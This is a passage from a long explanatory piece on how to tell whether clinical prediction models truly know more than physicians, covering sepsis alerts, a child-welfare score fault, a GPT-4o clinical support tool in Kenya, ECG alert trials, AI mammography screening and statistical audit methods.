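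The care patients received between the prediction and the outcome can help show whether the model's extra knowledge was real. Patients with asthma received intensive care, which could make a dangerous condition look safe. The emergency department patients in question had gone without a test and the treatment that might have followed, so good care could not explain their results. When care does distort the records, it usually makes sick patients look safer than they are. Where care helps, then, a warning from a model trained on outcomes under ordinary care is less likely than a reassurance to be wrong for this reason.

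### More recent cases

So far, the Swedish ECG model of 2026 belongs with the retinal and knee models. Its test in Taiwan used different hospitals and a different label, so it was harder than the tests most of the COVID-19 models faced. A shortcut based on Swedish machines, or on how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates, would probably have failed there. But the test included few rhythm-related arrests, so the model's accuracy outside Sweden remains quite uncertain.

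The asthma problem could in principle affect a model like this. If physicians had already given defibrillators to people with a certain abnormal tracing, those people would die suddenly less often, and a network could learn that the tracing is safe. That would be a reason to distrust a low score for such a patient, but not a high score for an untreated patient.

It is less clear whether the model that Rainey and colleagues (2025) tested on X-rays of arms and hands relied on a shortcut. Its accuracy dropped at an Australian hospital, as it would with a shortcut, but harder examinations or a different mix of injuries could also explain the drop. With only 21 examinations, the true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 34% to 78%. Failure at a new hospital is enough reason not to rely on a model there, even when nobody has found the cause.

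The table compares these cases. The last column assumes that the physician sees the model's output and her own patients, but no pooled records.

| Case | What the model used | What exposed the truth | Could a physician at the bedside have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee pain, 2021: real | Unidentified features of the knee | Patients' reported pain, later pain and later X-ray grades | She could learn of the pain, but not that the knee was its cause |
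| Cost as a proxy for illness, 2019: false | Insurance claims, which reflect access to care | Comparing scores with diagnoses and laboratory results | Only that one patient was sicker than his score, unless she knew the label |
| Sex from the retina, 2018–2021: real | Partly the fovea, the optic disc and nearby vessels | The recorded sex, and tests on other collections | Not from the photograph, though the patient's sex was obvious |
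| Pneumonia, 2018: partly false | The source of the X-ray as well as the lungs | Tests at other hospitals | Very unlikely, since she sees one hospital's X-rays |
| COVID-19, 2020: false | Side markers, annotations and borders | Tests at new hospitals, and redrawn images | Perhaps, if the model flagged nearly everyone |
| Untested heart attacks, 2022: largely real | Many facts in the record, weighed better than physicians weighed them | Later cardiac events, added ECGs and differences between shifts | No, because she rarely learned what happened to untested patients |
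| Asthma and pneumonia, 1990s and 2015: false for deciding whom to admit | Low death rates that resulted from intensive care | A readable rule, and knowledge of how hospitals treated asthma | Yes, if she saw the rule, but probably not from the score |
| Sudden death from the ECG, 2026: apparently real | Partly a slurred downstroke in aVL | Investigated deaths in another country | She could find the slur once she knew of it, but not confirm the risk |
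| X-rays of arms and hands, 2025: unreliable at a new hospital | Unknown | A small test in Australia | Single errors, if she read such X-rays well herself |

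## What has been observed where such systems are in use

Stored records can show whether a model's predictions were sound, but to learn what clinicians do with the predictions, researchers have to study hospitals and clinics that use them. Many US hospitals use a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

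### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, much lower than Epic had reported. Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise.

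Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the model's results at the hospital's alert threshold. Out of 1,000 stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would raise an alert in about 180 stays, but only about 23 of those would involve sepsis. Staff would therefore have to sort through nearly 160 false alarms and would get no warning about the other 47 patients with sepsis. The model also identified "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

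The first version did no better in two county emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there and typically gave no advance warning, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

### Predictions from the physician's own suspicion

An alert can be correct and still add nothing, because the patient's score may reflect what the physician already suspects. Suppose a physician sees a feverish, confused patient, suspects an infection, and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The orders appear in the record within minutes. In the records used to train the model, patients with such orders often had sepsis, so this patient's score rises. The physician then gets an alert about someone she is already treating. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics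 as an input.

A model can score well by relying on physicians' culture orders, without detecting sepsis itself. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and physicians order cultures for 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. A model that rates patients with a culture order as high risk and all others as low risk has an AUC of 0.87, counting ties as half. Before physicians order any cultures, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

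A fair test therefore has to use predictions made before the physicians acted. Kamran and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment* (2024), one of several studies that found the first version poor at ranking patients by risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from outside tests of that version. An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance.

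The problem extends beyond sepsis. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. The models given the most data used patient demographics, information known at admission, and first-day charges. A charge for a lactate test, for example, shows that somebody ordered the test but not the result. These models reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to published models that used the full medical record. The full-record models could therefore have achieved most of their accuracy by relying on clinicians' decisions, though this doesn't prove that they did.

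If a physician orders a culture on a hunch and the order raises the patient's score, she counts her hunch twice when she takes the higher score as confirmation. Radiologists did much the same in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The score could still help a night doctor responsible for 60 patients, who may not know which of them worried the day team.

### The second version of the sepsis model

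Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

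The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In the cases it caught, its median lead over that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. It therefore seems to detect some cases before clinicians act, which is much better evidence of a real advantage than the first version had. However, its inputs still include medications, procedures and nurses' assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may check him more often, and her concern could influence the model's prediction before anyone orders a culture.

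The label also depends on what clinicians do. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organs began to fail at around the same time. If the model warns about a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooks, the warning counts as a false alarm. If an alert leads a physician to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who is ill for some other reason, the alert may count as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version was introduced.

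A score can also be less useful at a given moment than its AUC for whole hospital stays suggests. In the 2026 preprint, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when measured per patient, but only 0.62 when measured per prediction. At the University of Michigan, the median patient received 93 predictions. A patient who develops sepsis on the fifth day may get a high score at some point in the stay, but the physician needs to know whether the current score means that sepsis is coming soon.

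### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

These studies measured the quality of the alerts but do not show whether physicians could tell true alerts from false ones. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study a similar question outside medicine. From August 2016, workers at the county's child-welfare hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The software calculated the score from public records, such as a family's earlier contact with child services. In the highest-risk cases, it labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

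For a time, the fault replaced some of the values in this calculation with zeros, making some families' scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families they investigated in this range, more than half of those whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' concern seems to have been justified.

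This is encouraging, but a worker who never looked at the score would also appear to correct it, because her own judgment and the correct score depend on many of the same facts. The workers did pay some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. They also investigated most of the families mistakenly given the label. They departed from individual wrong scores but apparently didn't discover the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered it if the software had displayed the values it was using.

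The workers had information the faulty score lacked, because they heard the call and could look up the correct values in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. A physician is in a similar position when a sepsis score is low because the software missed a lactate result that she can see in the chart. With the Swedish ECG model, however, she has no other facts to check the warning against. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether workers who start after a tool is introduced will do as well, and the same question applies to physicians who train with a score on the screen.

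### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics mostly in Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool that criticises clinicians' decisions as they make them. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship but are not physicians. The tool sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

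Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says that on any other day the child would have gone home, and she credits the tool with helping her. The tool's model, GPT-4o, can't hear a heartbeat, so it presumably relied on what she had typed. In this case the clinician had the private information, and the model helped her recognise its importance.

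*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to about half of its clinicians. For the others, it ran invisibly, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a first month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't.

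At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among those who could not. Penda then coached clinicians, showed each how they compared with their colleagues, and praised those who used the tool well. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% in the period when Penda was encouraging use.

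The encouragement probably improved care because most of the alerts were right. But it rewarded clinicians for resolving every red alert, including any that were wrong, so the lower share doesn't show that they could tell right alerts from wrong ones. Visits also began to trigger fewer red alerts. Clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or what to write to avoid an alert.

The physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green signal for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with red. However, when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

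The randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cited came next, from April to July 2025, this time without added incentives to use the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have helped modestly or not at all. The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but it was too small to detect rare harms.

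### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts from the trial and what the clinicians had done about them. Hospitals' logs usually show only whether staff accepted or overrode an alert, whereas these experts also judged whether the advice was any good. The counts in their diagram give this table:

| Experts' view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
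|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the bad advice and 22% of the good advice, so they seem to have had some ability to detect errors. But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. With only 42 examples of bad advice, their true rate of rejecting it could be from about 27% to 56%.

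If the experts are right, most of the clinicians' rejections were also mistaken. Of the 232 alerts they did not follow, 206 contained good advice. Good advice outnumbered bad by about 22 to one, so by the earlier arithmetic a cue would have to be more than 22 times as common with bad advice as with good to justify a rejection. The clinicians rejected bad advice at only 1.8 times the rate at which they rejected good advice.

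The experts considered 18 of the 232 rejections justified. But they had not met the patients, and some clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't write down, such as skipping a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it. The review also covered only red alerts, so it didn't measure how often clinicians trusted a green signal that was wrong.

A hospital that knew only that clinicians had rejected 23% of the alerts could not have told whether that was too many or too few, because the right rate depends on how often the advice is wrong. At the University of Michigan, 88% of the first sepsis model's alerts were false, and a physician with perfect judgment would have dismissed all of those. At Penda, a clinician with perfect judgment would have rejected only about 4% of the red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate. Overriding half of the alerts would have meant accepting many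 false alarms at Michigan and rejecting a lot of good advice at Penda.

### Time and alert volume

Clinicians may also accept or reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. During development, Penda found that if the tool responded only when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and felt awkward changing it. Penda therefore made the tool check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on to the next. The tool also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to cut the average wait to below three seconds. The median visit in the later trial lasted 11 minutes, which leaves little time to investigate a doubtful alert.

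Early versions also produced too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. The requests for these details were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to change how they worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may start ignoring alerts if there are too many.

Wong and colleagues estimate that hospital staff using the second version of Epic's sepsis model would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. If each check takes five minutes, that is 105 to 175 minutes of work for each patient found. A physician who has just checked 20 false alarms may dismiss the next alert without looking, and the log will record this the same way as a careful decision. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't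 make them more accurate.

### Liability for overriding

Physicians may also worry that a court will hold an override against them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this on mock jurors in a May 2025 *NEJM AI* study. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about one sued for missing a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had also missed the problem, and whether the jurors learned the AI's error rate.

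Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had found, and 78.7% did when she missed a cancer that it had found. When the AI had missed the problem too, the figures were 50.0% for the bleed and 63.5% for the cancer, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software. The AI's agreement did not protect the radiologist, since jurors were equally likely to side with her if she had used no AI, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

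Jurors were less likely to side against the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed case, when jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share siding with the plaintiff fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong, the share fell from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

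The jurors read short descriptions rather than sitting through a trial, so the percentages are a rough guide to real verdicts. They knew in every case that the patient had been ill. If half of the AI's positive findings are false, a radiologist with perfect judgment would reject that half, and none of those rejections would lead to a lawsuit over a missed disease. She therefore has a legal reason to act on a finding even when she thinks it is wrong. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order unnecessary follow-up scans to protect themselves. A log that counts such a scan as acceptance would make it look as though the radiologist believed the AI.

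Reading the scan twice may reduce the legal risk. A later study by some of the same researchers used another missed brain bleed, a case described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the plaintiff if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, than if she had read it twice. But a busy radiologist may not have time for a second reading. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants developers to disclose how well their products perform. A radiologist could use those figures in court, but they would be more useful in deciding whether to believe a finding.

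## Trials and other tests that can tell a real advantage from a mistaken one

A developer's performance figures help a radiologist decide whether to believe a finding only if the test that produced them could have exposed a false advantage. A model can reach a high AUC because it recognises disease, but also because its label is flawed, it repeats the physician's own suspicions, or it has learned a shortcut. Hospitals can do a lot to rule out the last three explanations with records they already hold, but they need trials to find out whether patients benefit.

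### Checks on stored records

Researchers can expose a mistake like the cost program's only by testing the model against an outcome that doesn't depend on what physicians usually do. Death nearly meets this standard because registries record it whether or not a physician suspected anything, although treatment can change who dies, as with the asthma rule. A heart attack is a weaker label because it is recorded only if someone orders the test. Radiologists often decide X-ray labels by vote, so a model that detects something they missed is marked wrong.

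Even with a good label, a model's predictions may only reflect what the physician already suspects. Researchers can check for this by scoring only the predictions made before the physician first orders a test or treatment, as they did with the newer sepsis model. External validation, which the COVID-19 models failed, can then expose shortcuts in the model, unless the same shortcuts also work at the other hospitals.

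All three checks can still miss a model that is wrong about one kind of patient. For that, a hospital has to compare predicted and observed risks within each group, which takes more patients than people tend to expect. If the model predicts a risk p for the group and the true risk is q, the number of patients needed is roughly

n = [1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the error and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table applies it to a model that predicts a 4% risk for a group of women. The last column assumes that one patient in 50 belongs to the group.

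| True risk | Women needed | Patients the hospital must have on record |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 235 | 12,000 |
| 6% | 850 | 43,000 |
| 5% | 3,200 | 161,000 |

A physician who sees 25 such women a year would need more than nine years to detect even the largest of these errors, and she would have to keep count. A hospital could detect it from its records, but it would probably check many groups. If it checks 20 and the model is sound for all of them, it should still expect one false alarm. A threshold strict enough to prevent that raises the number of women needed from 235 to about 420.

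### Whether physicians know something the model does not

A model can be well calibrated for a group and still miss differences within it that physicians can see, as with the patients who had identical records but did not all look grey. Such differences are hard to find in stored records because nobody wrote them down. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to detect them indirectly. Let X be the model's inputs, Y the outcome and Ŷ the physician's prediction. If physicians know nothing useful beyond X, then

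Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that, among patients with the same inputs, the physicians' predictions have no connection with what happens.

The test pairs patients whose inputs are identical. For each pair, a computer swaps the physicians' two predictions with 50% probability, then counts the errors across all pairs. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the physicians had no extra information, their real predictions should do about as well as the shuffled ones. If the real predictions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the physicians must have known something that wasn't in the inputs.

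Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding from the stomach or gut. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome: needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and being readmitted within 30 days.

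The physicians' decisions were right for 55% of patients. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% and caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. From these figures, a hospital might conclude that the physicians added nothing.

The pairs indicate that physicians used information beyond the score's inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions changed the number of errors in only 44. In each of these, physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Physicians had admitted that patient in 42 of the 44 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners as something physicians might have considered, since the score leaves them out and a physician can ask about them.

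The test detects extra information but doesn't measure how much it is worth. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, so they seldom made different decisions within a pair. A model given each patient's medication list might also get some of the same information. To see whether physicians add anything to a particular model, a hospital can use that model's prediction as X.

The recorded outcomes may also make admission look more justified than it was. A patient in hospital may have an urgent procedure for a bleed that would have stopped unnoticed at home, and this would count in favour of the decision to admit. Alur and colleagues think the problem is limited, because they could see readmissions and because a specialist, not the emergency physician, decides on the procedure. That is reasonable, but some doubt remains.

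No two X-rays are identical, so this test won't work on images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for patients whom a whole collection of models can't tell apart. A group S qualifies if every model f in the collection satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. Within the group, in other words, no model's output rises and falls with the outcome to any useful extent. If physicians' judgments do, they add something that none of these models provides.

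They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models from a public competition. The task was to recognise atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. On 148 of the X-rays, every model reported it. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. Three radiologists read the same images:

| | False alarms corrected, out of 42 | True cases missed, out of 106 |
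|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 18 | 17 |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 |
| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 |

All three radiologists could partly separate patients whom the models did not distinguish. But if the hospital had let them overrule the models on these X-rays, the first and third would each have gained one correct reading and the second would have lost nine. The models were right in 106 of these cases and wrong in 42, so overruling them on a radiologist's "no" would improve accuracy only if that "no" was more than 2.5 times as common when the models were wrong as when they were right. The ratios for the three radiologists were 2.7, 1.7 and 2.9. A "no" would be better used as a reason for a second look or as part of a combined estimate.

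The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage didn't come from private information about the patient. Part of the advantage may not have been real, because the label was a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share their habits. The researchers found similar results for two of four other conditions and had too few cases to judge the remaining two.

### Whether the model knows something physicians do not

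A hospital can take patients whom physicians judged to be at similar risk and check whether the model still separates those who had bad outcomes from those who didn't. Suppose physicians estimate that 1,000 patients with chest pain each have about a 5% risk of a heart attack, and 50 have one. If 40 of those 50 were in the half that the model rated as higher risk, the model's ratings contain information that the physicians' estimates left out. If 25 were in each half, the ratings add nothing to those estimates, even if the model's AUC over all patients is high.

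Whether the model appears to have an advantage depends on how precisely physicians record their judgments. If the chart says only "sent home", it groups patients the physician was sure about with others she worried about. The model may then seem to have information she lacked when it has only detected her worry from an extra blood test she ordered. Physicians should therefore write down their own risk estimate as a percentage before seeing the model's.

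If physicians and the model each have information the other lacks, combining their judgments could work better than relying on either alone, though the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not achieve this.

### Patients whom nobody tested

The reversed test needs outcomes for patients whom physicians judged safe, and these are often missing. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail. A court can observe whether released defendants return, but not whether jailed defendants would have, and the released defendants are not a random sample.

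A model might flag 1,000 patients as likely to have a disease, of whom physicians test 200 and find 40 positive, or 20%. If the physicians chose well, the rate among the other 800 may be only 2%, which means they missed 16 cases. In that case, the model was wrong to flag most of the 800, and the physicians could tell because they had information the model lacked. But if they chose no better than chance, the rate among the 800 is also 20% and they missed 160 cases, even though the 200 test results are the same.

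Testing a random 100 of the 800 should distinguish the two cases. The hospital should expect about two positive results in the first case and about 20 in the second, and chance would rarely make one look like the other. A result in between would leave more doubt. If five patients test positive, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The sample has to be random because physicians would otherwise choose the patients who worry them. Testing patients at random is easy to justify for a blood test but much harder for a procedure that carries its own risks.

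Where random testing isn't possible, researchers can partly replace it by comparing physicians who test at different rates. Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency among judges, and a physician who tests often is the medical equivalent of a lenient judge. Suppose she tests 400 of her 1,000 patients, while a colleague with similar patients tests 200 of his 1,000 and finds 30 positive. Researchers can take her 400 results, keep only the 200 patients whom the model rates highest, and count the positives. If there are 45, the model would have chosen better than the colleague did.

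This method works only if patients are assigned to physicians by chance, and it reveals nothing about patients whom no physician tests. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses the second problem by proposing that when experts all make the same decision about a kind of case, those cases be added to the data as though the experts were right. This is sensible if the experts agree because they know something relevant, but if they all make the same mistake, the model will learn it, and only testing such patients at random would reveal it.

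### A trial of warnings that physicians could not check

Even a model that uses real information physicians lack may not help anyone. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested whether such a model helps patients, using a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of death from an ECG. The trial included 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan, and randomized each patient to determine whether the physician would receive the network's warnings.

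The system sent a warning when a patient's risk was above the 95th percentile of an earlier population. The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events* gives the wording, which asked the physician to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions". Physicians could also open the ECG and the prediction. In the control group the network ran silently. The table combines the trial's published results with figures for the flagged patients from *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*:

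| | Physicians received alerts | Physicians did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged as high risk | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Deaths within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 16% | 23% |
| Deaths from heart disease among flagged patients | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Over 90 days, the death rate was 17% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 1% to 30% lower). Among flagged patients it was 31% lower (10% to 47%). The cardiologist Eric Topol points out in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that almost all the benefit was in this group, where about seven fewer patients in every 100 died.

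The control group provides partial evidence on whether the model knew more than the physicians. Physicians treated these patients as usual, without the scores, and 23% of the flagged patients died, compared with about 2.5% of the others. So the model had identified a danger that ordinary care did not remove. But nobody asked the physicians which patients they were already worried about, and they might have named many of the same ones.

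The result also shows that a warning can help even if the physician can't verify it. Flagged patients received more intensive care when their physicians got the alerts. Closer attention is a fairly safe response to a warning that may be wrong, but implanting a defibrillator or withdrawing a treatment is not. Physicians may not have needed to tell correct alerts from false ones, and the trial doesn't show that they could.

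Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the alerts saved lives. Deaths from heart disease account for only about two of the seven percentage points. With roughly 700 flagged patients in each group, that is one or two heart disease deaths in the alert group and about 16 in the control group, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. In the control group, the network's risk level also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis. Its scores tended to rise with age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score. The network may have detected something in the ECG that physicians could not see, or its alerts may have reminded busy physicians about patients who were visibly very ill.

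A third group could have distinguished between these explanations. Its physicians would have received the same message about the same number of patients, chosen by age and vital signs alone. If those patients had done equally well, the benefit would have come from the reminder, and the ECG would have added little.

The same physicians treated patients in both groups. The trial understates the benefit if the alerts made them more watchful with everybody, and overstates it if flagged patients took intensive-care beds that control patients needed. Many of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the network. An August 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, covered no other randomised trial that reported lower mortality as its main result, so the finding needs repeating.

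### Trials reported in 2025 and 2026

A similar ECG system for detecting a weakly pumping heart had no such effect on hospital patients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports that 17.1% of patients had a heart ultrasound when physicians received the system's results and 17.3% when they did not. Mortality was also about the same (4.3% and 4.5%). Even an accurate warning can't prevent deaths unless it changes what physicians do. These figures don't show whether the physicians doubted the results, overlooked them, or already knew what they needed to know.

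An analysis that includes only the patients for whom someone acted loses the protection of randomisation. A 2025 review, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, describes an earlier English trial in which a model selected people for heart-rhythm tests. Doctors diagnosed rhythm problems in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the screening group and 4.93% of those in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure was 9.41% among those who took the tests, but people who turn up for a test may differ from those who don't, for example because they have noticed symptoms.

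The largest of these trials, MASAI, tested AI in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for 105,934 women who entered between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software in the AI group scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

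The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening missed and that was diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a good measure for the purpose because it counts cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit was 18%, so AI-supported screening passed. The data don't establish that it reduced interval cancers.

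Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and that there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without.

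Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers probably grew so slowly that the next screening would have found them in time, and a few might never have caused harm. Others may have been dangerous cancers caught early. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, though chance could explain that difference too.

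MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists and software can work well together on a task where the radiologist can inspect the marked spot. It compared the overall results of reading systems, so it doesn't show how often radiologists rejected a wrong mark. Its findings are compatible with the earlier mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, because a system can do well even if its users catch few wrong suggestions, provided those are rare enough.

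### A harmful model that keeps passing its tests

After a hospital introduces a model, it may check from time to time that the predictions are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such checks can miss serious harm. In the paper's example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only those predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

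Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the centre used to treat them all:

| | Survived six months before the model | Survived six months after it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, still treated | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour, no longer treated | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and they now do worse because of that prediction. Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUC goes up. A physician who follows the patients with fast-growing tumours will repeatedly see its predictions come true.

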